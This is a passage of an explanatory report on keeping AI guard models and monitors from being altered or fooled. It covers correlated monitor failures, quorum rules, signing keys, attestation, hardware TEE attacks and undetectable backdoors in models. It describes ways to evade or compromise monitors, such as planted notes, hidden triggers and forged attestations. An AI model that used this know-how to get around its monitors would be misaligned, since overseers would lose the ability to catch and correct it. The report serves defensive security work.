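A more promising combination is a language model with a component that works differently. Yang also tested a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the language model judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules did much worse in areas they were not written for, missing 53% of harmful actions in one unfamiliar set. On a collection from another team, the rules and judges were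 only about halfway to independence. Yang therefore claims only to have found no correlation in the main data, and warns that nobody was trying to defeat the monitors during the tests.

Some of the correlation between safeguards' failures comes from the requests themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards and found that much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures reflected how easily the unprotected model would give each kind of harmful answer. No choice of safeguards can completely remove this overlap.

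### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Industrial engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent components. They usually model it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta factor became the standard model because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

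Take a shutdown valve that fails to close one time in 100, and put a second one like it on the same pipe. Multiplying the probabilities suggests that both will fail one time in 10,000. With a beta factor, the estimate for two valves that each fail with probability *q* becomes

probability that both fail = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

For β = 12%, the first term is 0.0012 and the second is about 0.00008. Both valves therefore fail about one time in 780, nearly 13 times the rate given by simple multiplication. A third valve would leave the first term unchanged, so it would barely help. The operator would gain more by finding out what the valves have in common, which might be a maintenance procedure or a batch of bad seals.

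The 12% comes from Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, who reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values between 11% and 20% for different types of equipment, where a 2013 handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The rate varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so an operator can't assume the average applies to its own installation.

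An intruder makes β even harder to estimate. When corrosion damages a part that two valves share, it does so by chance, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an adversary is "free to look for what they share". If one administrator account controls both guards in the example, β is effectively 1 for attacks through that account, regardless of the guards' past record.

### Shared exposure to one attacker

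All the studies of language models measured mistakes by unaltered models, not tampering. One intruder could compromise two monitors that never make the same mistake if the same account can change both. If two companies each run an identical copy of a monitor, the copies share every mistake, but an intruder has to break in twice to alter both. Accuracy tests don't show who can change the monitors, so the operator has to trace that separately.

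Anyone who controlled an update channel could replace every monitor that depends on it. One of Yang's judges depended on such a channel, because it ran on a model that a provider served over the internet. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field in the record of each call. Nothing suggests that these substitutions were an attack.

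Shared software creates the same problem. If guards from three makers receive their requests through LiteLLM, a tampered version can withhold a request from all three. Shared training data can also lead guards to make the same mistakes and leave them vulnerable to the same tampering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendors train on overlapping public data and often start from the same base models, so poisoned data could give several vendors' guards the same hidden exception.

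These connections make voting less reliable. Suppose the shops have five monitors, three in the company's cloud account, one with the guard's maker and one with the payment processor. Five monitors tolerate two altered ones under the rule *n* > 2*f*, but one stolen cloud password gives the intruder three votes, which is a majority. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar objection to applying the *n* > 3*f* rule to AI monitors that share a model family, prompt or data.

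The operator can instead list the groups of monitors that could be compromised together, and allow an action only if the monitors that approve it don't all belong to one group. For the shops, that means requiring approvals from at least two of the three account holders. An intruder with the cloud password then can't approve a false refund or block a genuine one.

Zanolini tested this kind of rule on monitors that shared evidence rather than accounts. Twelve small language models from four families checked proposed payments against three separate records, and each model read only one record. A forged record misled only the models that read it. A rule requiring approval from readers of at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

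The rule failed its worst-case test because one planted note led so many models to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvers all read the same record. Adding a monitor that applies fixed rules, which text cannot influence, solved this for the attacks in the study. Zanolini's attacks deceived monitors whose code was intact, so they are only indirect evidence about tampering. But they show that an operator can lose the protection by grouping the monitors wrongly or overlooking a weakness that cuts across the groups.

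Staggering updates can reduce the risk from a shared update channel. The company could install a new version on one monitor, compare its verdicts with the others' for a few days, and only then update the next. An altered version would have to behave normally during that time to reach every monitor.

Accounts are harder to separate within one company, because a senior administrator can often reset all their passwords. To have a monitor that administrator can't control, the shops' provider would have to let another organisation run it, and that organisation would then see the customers' messages.

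## The case that technical checks need law and accountable people behind them

Signatures, known-answer tests and extra monitors all leave some person in charge, such as the manager who signs the safety component or the administrator who can reset every password. These methods do not restrain that person. Supporters of legal and organisational measures therefore want somebody to be answerable for the component, however good the technical checks are.

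In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made an early version of this argument. Using two small robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, they asked whether a robot built to protect people would also be easy to turn against them.

### A robot with an ethical layer

The experiment imitates a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on which cup it is. Two marked circles on the floor replace the cups. A red Nao, a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall, plays the human player and walks towards one of the circles without knowing which is correct. A blue Nao acts as the player's assistant and knows the answer.

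The assistant has an "ethical layer", a separate set of programs added to the robot's ordinary controller. The layer can stop the controller from taking an action or force it to take one. About once a second it runs through three steps:

1. *Generate.* The layer lists five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left circle, walk to the right circle, point left or point right.
2. *Predict.* It infers from the player's direction of movement which circle the player is heading for. A simple simulation then estimates where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the player goes wherever the assistant points.
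3. *Evaluate.* It scores each predicted outcome and makes the robot take the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

The score depends on *d*, the distance in metres between a robot's predicted final position and the wrong circle:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot scores about 0.08 when it stands on the wrong circle and more than 0.99 when it stands a metre away from it. The layer calculates *q*(human) for the player and *q*(robot) for the assistant, and a single line of code determines which value counts.

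| Version | The line | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*(human) | Pointed to the correct circle if the player was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*(robot) | Walked to the correct circle itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*(human) | Pointed to the wrong circle if the player was heading for the correct one |

Suppose the player is walking towards the wrong circle. Doing nothing scores 0.08 and pointing to the correct circle scores nearly 1, so the ethical version points to it. The minus sign changes these scores to −0.08 and nearly −1, so the aggressive version does nothing and lets the player lose.

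Vanderelst and Winfield plot only three runs of each situation, but the results follow almost directly from the code, so more runs would add little. The experiment doesn't show how readily people would follow a robot's advice, because the red robot's program made it obey.

### Why an altered layer can be worse than a missing one

Deleting the layer would leave the assistant standing still, because it starts each game without a destination. The player would then have to guess, and would win about half the games. A player who follows the assistant's pointing wins nearly every game with the ethical version and almost none with the aggressive version. The aggressive version still predicts the player's movements and has the correct answer, but it uses both against the player.

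Vanderelst and Winfield think this danger comes with any ethical robot. To protect people, a robot needs some understanding of their weaknesses, preferences and emotions, and an unscrupulous manufacturer could use the same understanding to harm them.

How far this applies to a guard model depends on what the guard can do. If an intruder reversed the verdicts of the shops' guard, it would refuse almost every honest request, and customers would soon complain. An intruder could do little else with a guard that only allows or blocks requests. The ethical layer was more dangerous because it also chose the robot's actions. A component that advises customers would be closer to the ethical layer. If an intruder altered a program that warns shoppers about fraudulent sellers, the program could recommend those sellers instead.

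In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Winfield describes building such machines as a way to study what moral behaviour requires, but remains sceptical about using them in the real world. One reason for caution, from the 2016 experiments, is that the rules are a single point of vulnerability. An attacker can change the line that evaluates outcomes without changing any of the code that predicts people's behaviour. The refund limit in the running example is a similar vulnerability.

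But a small change is not necessarily hard to detect. An integrity check would reveal the added minus sign, and a colleague reading the edited line might well notice it.

### The secure server

Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which a robot would have to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and would be disabled if authentication failed. They thought this feasible but "unlikely to deter determined unethical designers, or hackers". They therefore concluded that preventing unethical robots was beyond the scope of engineering and would need regulation and legislation, with human beings always responsible for how robots behave.

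The paper doesn't explain this judgement in detail, but a designer who controls the whole machine can leave out the server check, connect the robot to a different server, or sign the aggressive rules as the approved version. In the last case, every hash would match.

Engineering can do more than the paper acknowledges, even against a dishonest designer. Proof-of-guardrail, for example, lets a user check whether the developer ran the promised guardrail. But the user must ask for the proof and be free to refuse the service without it. A warehouse worker next to a colleague's forklift has no such choice, so a law would have to require the check on the worker's behalf.

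"Hackers" covers two kinds of attacker. A hacker who owns the robot and wants to remove its restrictions is in much the same position as the designer. An intruder who breaks in over a network usually can't replace the hardware or choose which server the other machines trust. Remote attestation, a more developed form of the secure server, could therefore expose a guard altered by such an intruder, and Vanderelst and Winfield's argument gives little reason to doubt this.

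The argument is even stronger if the intruder steals an employee's password. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with an imagined attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving away their login details. If a stolen login let an intruder approve an altered guard, the server would accept it as genuine. The operator therefore needs rules about who may approve a change, and people who would notice an approval that none of them gave.

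Criminal law does little to deter intruders in another country. The US charges over Triton, for example, became public more than four years after the attack. Laws can have more effect on the companies that make and operate safety components, because regulators can identify and fine them.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses tampering almost explicitly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit a vulnerability to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, their technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and crafted inputs.

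Article 15 doesn't mention edited rules files or deleted logs, though its general duty seems broad enough to include them. Stolen passwords are less clear, because a court would have to decide whether logging in with one exploits a vulnerability of the system. The shops' refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case the article wouldn't apply to it.

The duty is also not yet in effect. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless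 their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Digital Omnibus also changed the definition of "safety component". The term now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. A guard against false refunds probably falls outside this definition, because it protects the shops' money rather than anyone's safety.

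*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives the maximum fine for a violation as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Because the company pays this fine rather than the intruder, it has a reason to invest in checks, but also to keep quiet about a successful attack.

### The Machinery Regulation

EU law deals more directly with altered safety software in machines. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, lists software that performs safety functions among its examples of safety components, along with components that use machine learning. Two parts of its Annex III concern tampering:

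- **Section 1.1.9** requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it has installed. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in the software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.
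- **Section 1.2.1** requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover the five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year.

Recording legitimate changes as well makes sense, because the machine usually can't determine whether the person making a change has permission. But neither section specifies where to keep the log or who should read it. Under Section 1.2.1, the log's only purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. A log that nobody reads until an authority asks for it may help investigators, but it won't reduce how long an altered component stays in use.

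The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction moved the date, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that there is no transition period. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January must comply with the old directive, and later ones with the new regulation.

Manufacturers tried to delay the tampering requirements. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, which represents machine tool makers, asked for them to take effect at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. That law's main deadline is in December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*. CECIMO objected that the relevant standards would arrive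 only in late 2026. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay. The Digital Omnibus amended the Machinery Regulation in July but left the starting date of both requirements unchanged.

One of the standards is EN 50742, which, according to IBF Solutions, aims to ensure that unauthorised outside interference can't compromise a machine's safety functions. The draft listed in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) covers secure interfaces, logging and the collection of evidence.

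The Digital Omnibus removed AI components in machinery from the direct scope of Article 15 and requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a two-year gap. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

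For tampering, the gap looks smaller than Social Europe suggests. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require the machine to protect its safety software and keep evidence of changes, and Article 15 wouldn't have applied to AI in regulated products before August 2028. However, the regulation's current text has no specific rule on poisoned training data. If a brake was trained on such data before its approval and learned not to work in certain cases, there might be no evidence of an intervention.

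### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Banerjee and Aarne write that the United States has no framework for AI integrity comparable to RAND's work on preventing the theft of model weights. They recommend that the National Institute of Standards and Technology create voluntary security frameworks covering a model's whole life. They also propose government exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure and private companies try to poison frontier models. The frameworks and exercises would give companies guidance and evidence, but a company that prefers to save the money could ignore a voluntary framework.

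In 2025, the British government consulted on its approach to the EU machinery rules, and it published its response in February 2026. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says the response signals significant changes for manufacturers. British companies that sell machines in the EU will have to meet the EU requirements in any case.

### Two approvals for each change

The simplest organisational measure is to require two people to agree before a safety component changes, though neither Article 15 nor the two machinery sections specifies a number. One employee proposes a new guard or refund limit, and another has to approve it before the service will load it. Software should enforce the rule, because an intruder with a stolen password will ignore a written policy.

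The protection depends heavily on how many people can approve changes. Suppose each approver's account has a 1% chance of falling into an intruder's hands in a given year, independently of the others. The intruder's chance of obtaining enough accounts is then:

| People who can approve | One approval required | Two approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 40 | 33% | 6.1% |

A company that lets any two of its 40 engineers approve a change is worse protected than one that requires a single approval from a group of four. The real risks are higher than they would be if each account were compromised independently, because one deceptive email can fool several colleagues, and an administrator who can reset passwords may be able to supply both approvals.

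The second approver also has to understand the change. Anyone can see that a refund limit has gone from 500 euros to 5,000, but a retrained guard's weights are unreadable, so the approver would have to confirm where they came from and repeat some of the tests independently. If the company makes several changes a day, approving them can easily become a habit, much as the operators at Petro Rabigh routinely dismissed alarms.

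The rule also has to allow for emergencies. If fraudsters find a way past the guard at night, the company can't wait until a second manager wakes up. It could let one person lower the refund limit or suspend refunds, but require two people to raise the limit or loosen the guard. An intruder with one stolen account could then disrupt the service but couldn't pay out false refunds.

### Separate administrators, incident reports and audits

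Two approvals are of little use if one of the approvers can edit the record afterwards. The company should therefore have different people change the guard, approve changes, and keep the log of what changed. The person who keeps the log should have no access to the guard, and the engineers should not be able to delete log entries. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend access controls, tamper-proof logging and programmes to detect insiders who misuse their access. A small company without enough staff for this can pay an outside firm to keep the log.

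Incident reports let other companies learn from an attack. If an intruder alters guards at three companies, each may take the change for an engineering mistake until it hears about the other two. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share threat information. In the EU, reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Reports could also provide the first figures on how often tampering happens, although companies can report only what they notice. Fines may make them less willing to look, so a regulator could offer lower penalties to companies that report promptly.

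An outside auditor can check whether the people inside the company follow the rules. EU machinery law already requires some outside assessment. According to Gowling WLG, an independent body will have to certify safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. ETUC reports that industry associations asked to delay these assessments by at least 24 months, a request it opposed. An assessment before a product goes on sale can reveal a badly protected update path, but not an alteration made a year later.

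To find those, the auditor has to return and compare the changes on the machines with the company's approvals. If the shops' provider makes 200 changes in a year and one is an intruder's, an auditor who checks only 20, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of including it. A program could compare all 200 with the approvals every day, leaving the auditor to investigate any change that nobody admits to approving.

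## Whether the checking system can itself be trusted

Whether an auditor or a daily program compares changes with approvals, the result is reliable only if the signatures and logs are genuine. Supporters of cryptographic proof accept this, but argue that their method leaves people with only a few things to trust, which a company can guard closely. For the shops' provider, these would be the signing keys, the verifier with its approved hashes, the server's processor, and the manufacturer that certifies the processor. Critics reply that an intruder will attack these instead.

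Both views can be right, because a small trusted base leaves fewer places to defend, but a failure there does more damage than an ordinary break-in. If an intruder alters the monitor but not the base, the monitor's hash no longer matches. An intruder who has the signing key can make the altered monitor the approved version, and it will then pass every later check. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how hard each part of the base is for different attackers to compromise.

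### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who controls a computer that can use the signing key can approve an altered safety or monitoring component without copying the key. For the newer Triconex controllers, the signing certificates were on the engineers' workstation, and in 2017 ICS-CERT thought it "very feasible" that Triton's makers would update their malware to use them. Allowing only certain network addresses to connect to the controller wouldn't have helped either, because the intruder could work from the permitted workstation.

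The usual response is to keep the signing key off the network. After the Triton attack, Schneider Electric advised owners to keep their programming terminals in locked cabinets and connect them only to the safety network. Wang and colleagues propose signing terminals that stay switched off between uses, so an intruder on the company's network can't reach the key.

The intruder can still alter a new guard before an employee carries it to the terminal, which will sign any file it receives, including the altered one. To catch this, the company could build the guard's program twice on separate machines and compare the hashes of the two files before signing. That works only if the same source code always produces the same file. A trained model is harder to check this way, because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights.

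If changing a safety component requires two people's signatures, an attacker needs two keys. But if both signers read the component's hash from the same compromised computer, both will sign the altered version. Each signer therefore has to calculate the hash on a separate machine.

### Public release logs

A public log can help a company detect the use of a stolen signing key. The company records the hash of every signed release in a log that another organisation runs, and its servers refuse any release that isn't in the log. A thief who wants to load an altered safety component then has to publish its hash in the log, where the company can see that none of its staff made the entry.

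Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This top hash depends on every entry. Proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the operator later changes or deletes an entry, anyone who kept an earlier top hash can detect the change.

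A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the servers and another to the company. To prevent this, outside witnesses can sign the top hash they have seen, and the servers can require signatures from several witnesses.

The log also needs regular checking. If staff look at it once a day, an altered guard could run for most of a day before anyone notices. The servers could instead wait an hour after a release is published before loading it, while a program checks new log entries against the company's approvals every few minutes. Urgent repairs would then take an hour longer, unless the company keeps a faster route for emergencies, which it would also have to protect.

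A log entry identifies a software release but doesn't describe what the software does. Google, for example, publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines (which run inside a TEE) and signs the firmware's measurements. But it doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on TEEs. A customer can confirm that a server runs Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does.

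### Changes after the check

A check at start-up would have missed Triton, because the malware changed the firmware only in memory. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated a hardware version of this problem, called Battering RAM. They built a small device that fits inside a server and described it as "behaving transparently during startup and passing all trust checks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). They could later switch it on to interfere with protected memory.

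One reply is to measure the running guard repeatedly. If the measurements come on the hour, an intruder can restore the genuine guard at 10:59 and alter it again at 11:01, so the timing has to be unpredictable. With random measurements at an average rate of *r* per hour, an alteration that is present for *h* hours is caught with probability

1 − e^(−*rh*)

Measuring once an hour on average catches 95% of alterations that last three hours, but only 8% of those that last five minutes. Measuring once a minute catches more than 99% of the five-minute alterations. A guard model with eight billion weights, such as Llama Guard 3, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One processor core can hash it in about 11 seconds, assuming a reasonable speed of 1.5 gigabytes a second. Measuring every minute would therefore occupy a core for nearly a fifth of the time, and copying the weights out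 of a graphics processor would add to that.

Repeated measurement works only if the intruder can't control the measuring program. Triton disabled the controller's own firmware check, and an intruder who controls a server's kernel could keep a genuine copy of the guard and have the measuring program read that instead of the altered one.

The guard can also be isolated by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE). To alter it, even for five minutes, an intruder would then need a flaw in the guard's own program or in the TEE. Isolation is the stronger protection against an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server, provided that the hardware works as intended.

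### What the measurement leaves out

An intruder can also alter something that nobody measures. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, the guard model ran at an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the model but not the model's weights. Jin and colleagues note that the measured program can require the service to present its genuine certificate. This stops someone on the network from impersonating the service, but someone inside the service could still swap the model. Providers also replace models when there is no attack, as happened with one of Yang's judge models.

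If the operator also runs and measures the guard model's weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), as Cohere does with its models, the verifier has to trust the GPU's attestation as well as the CPU's.

Another gap is that the agent is not measured, so it might bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only written instructions. Every tool the agent uses would then have to be part of the measured program, so adding a tool would change the approved hash. A developer who needs more freedom could run the agent in a separate TEE that can exchange only messages with the guardrail.

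The software that starts the machine runs beneath the guard and the agent. A cloud server gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware and can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's kernel runs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers showed in 2025 that altered tables can give the host access to protected memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the result on AMD hardware. Intel's start-up firmware can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly. But Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so its customers have no official values to compare the measurements with.

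Measuring more of the system can close these gaps, but it also makes the approved values change more often. A company that updates its guard, tools and start-up software every week has to approve new hashes every week. Its staff may start approving them without looking closely, which would give someone with a stolen signing key a better chance of going unnoticed.

### Physical attacks in 2025

TEEs failed in a more basic way in autumn 2025, when researchers published three attacks on the processors most of these services rely on. The attacks affected Intel's TEE technologies, SGX and TDX, and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

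| Attack | Made public | Technology affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory | About $1,000 |

Each attack required someone to open a server and fit a device to it. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The excerpt he quotes says TEE.fail takes three minutes, while the Ritual employee's forum post gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and up to 45 for WireTap. A maintenance worker could plausibly find that much time alone with a server. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that Battering RAM leaves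 no trace.

The most damaging result for a guard model is the theft of attestation keys, which a machine uses to sign reports about its own software. The TEE.fail team used such a key to forge a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An attacker could use the same key to sign a report containing the approved guard's hash while the server ran something else. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said that stolen keys could also compromise Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, so moving the guard's weights into a protected graphics processor doesn't avoid the problem.

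The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to forge reports, all without entering the victim's data centre. Suppose an intruder has broken into the shops' provider over the network and diverts customers' messages to that server. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, it will accept the forged one. Remote intruders can therefore use the physical attacks too, unless the verifier knows which machines to expect.

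### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel pointed to a 2021 publication that already stated this limit, and didn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

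Intel says its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks memory integrity, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the processors that the later attack concerns. A company that buys these newer processors is therefore better protected against Battering RAM but still exposed to the later attack.

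The manufacturers stated the limit in advance, but their customers may have heard otherwise. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI developers, repeats the company Vaultody's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". It also lists Intel's and AMD's technologies as off-the-shelf solutions.

A manufacturer can usually fix a flaw in software or firmware by publishing an update, and attestation can show whether a machine has installed it. The 2025 attacks exploit the way the hardware encrypts memory, so an update can't remove the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic.

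### Proof of who owns a machine

The main response in 2026 was therefore to establish who controls the machine. An operator that owns its servers can give its verifier a list of their processors' identifiers, but an outside customer needs the owner to vouch for those processors.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a working draft from July, describes a format Intel is developing for signed statements that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation. If an intruder forges an attestation with a key from a server at home, the identifiers don't match.

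Sakurai's design does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It added about 5 milliseconds to each verification in tests on Intel hardware. The Arm version has run only on an emulator. An earlier design, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), links the attestation to evidence from a separate security chip. Sakurai objects that the chip adds another target for attackers and takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond.

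Ownership statements also add another signing key that must be trusted. Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Their format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default. If a company sells a server after one year and nobody resets it, the statement could stay valid for four more. Sakurai's design includes a list of revoked certificates for such cases.

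Neither design stops someone with physical access to the owner's machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes that attacker. The remaining protection is the building's physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes guards and biometric locks at large data centres, and argues that an attack there would involve enough people to leave traces or produce a whistleblower. However, a trusted technician would need fewer accomplices.

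According to the same post, every blockchain network that relied on TEEs and published a response either already restricted who could join or introduced restrictions afterwards. None said that a valid attestation alone would remain enough.

### A software attack on AMD processors

A later attack matters more than the physical ones for tampering by a remote intruder, because it uses only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware. Administrators can replace firmware remotely on many servers, so an intruder with the right administrator's login may be able to do it too.

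AMD had designed the system so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each version, numbered from 0 to 255, gets a different secret. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

secret(*v*) = the root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

Someone who steals the secret for version 10 can hash it again to get the secret for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. When AMD repairs a flaw, it raises the version number, so the stolen secret can't be used to impersonate the new version. The design fails if somebody obtains the root secret, because every version's secret is derived from it. With it, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had already repaired.

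A verifier couldn't detect such a forgery from ownership statements, because the processor does belong to the company. The safest remedy is to stop accepting Milan processors. An operator that has to keep using them could at least investigate unexplained restarts, since this firmware loads when the server starts.

Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and issued a security notice. The experiments used one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, and don't show that later generations have the same flaw.

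### Which attackers can exploit these weaknesses

The case for cryptographic proof is strong against a remote intruder who has neither approval rights nor control of the host. The intruder's best chance is to exploit something the company forgot to measure, or a flaw that lets them change the guard in memory. The company can reduce both risks by measuring the whole path from request to verdict and running it in a TEE. Its verifier should accept only processors on the company's own list.

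A thief with an employee's credentials is a more serious problem. An administrator's login may give the thief control of the host, which on a Milan server could be enough to defeat attestation. A thief whose stolen login has approval rights doesn't need a hardware flaw. Offline keys, several independent signatories and a closely watched log all make these attacks harder, and they cost far less than replacing processors. A company would do better to take its signing key off networked computers before it pays for attestation.

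Physical access matters most to customers who don't know who runs the server. A company that uses its own locked server room mainly has to worry about its staff and contractors. Attestation on current processors can't protect the company from a technician who has the equipment for a physical attack and controls the server's operating system.

Tests of the whole checking system would make the dispute easier to settle. Jin and colleagues put a guardrail in a TEE without trying to break the TEE, and Shen and Qin broke a TEE that held no guard, but neither study tested both together. An operator could hire testers to try to alter the guard without the verifier detecting the change, once with an ordinary employee's login and once with full control of the host. The results would show whether attackers mostly steal approvals, exploit unmeasured parts or attack the hardware. A few failed attempts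 would be weak evidence that the system is secure, because even 29 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about one in ten.

Records of real break-ins would be better still. If companies that use attestation reported what intruders tried, others could see whether intruders turn to attacking the trusted base, as critics expect, or give up and look for easier victims. There seems to be no public collection of such records for AI safety and monitoring components.

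## Whether an alteration built to stay hidden can be found

Secure keys and sound hardware prove only that the running guard is the one someone approved. An attacker can try to alter the guard before that approval, so that its verdicts stay correct except on inputs that only the attacker knows how to produce. Researchers call such a hidden exception a backdoor, and the input feature that activates it a trigger.

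Suppose the shops' provider buys its guard from an outside firm, and someone there has trained it to allow any refund request with the customer's address written in one odd way. The guard still blocks every other false refund. It passes known-answer tests, the share of blocked requests stays the same, and the hash matches because the file was already altered when the provider approved it. In tests of an attack called Cleave, from November 2026, altered models kept refusal rates of up to 99% on routine safety checks.

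A tester might still find an odd address by luck, but in 2022 four theorists proved that a malicious maker can prevent that too.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them which few digits to change so that the model approves them.

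Honest training produces a model *h*, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The malicious maker uses a different procedure, which produces a model *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the maker can turn any input *x* into a nearly identical input *x′* that gets the opposite verdict:

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key. The definition comes in two strengths:

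- **Black-box undetectable.** The buyer can send the model any inputs and see its verdicts, but can't look inside.
- **White-box undetectable.** The buyer has the complete description of the model, including every weight.

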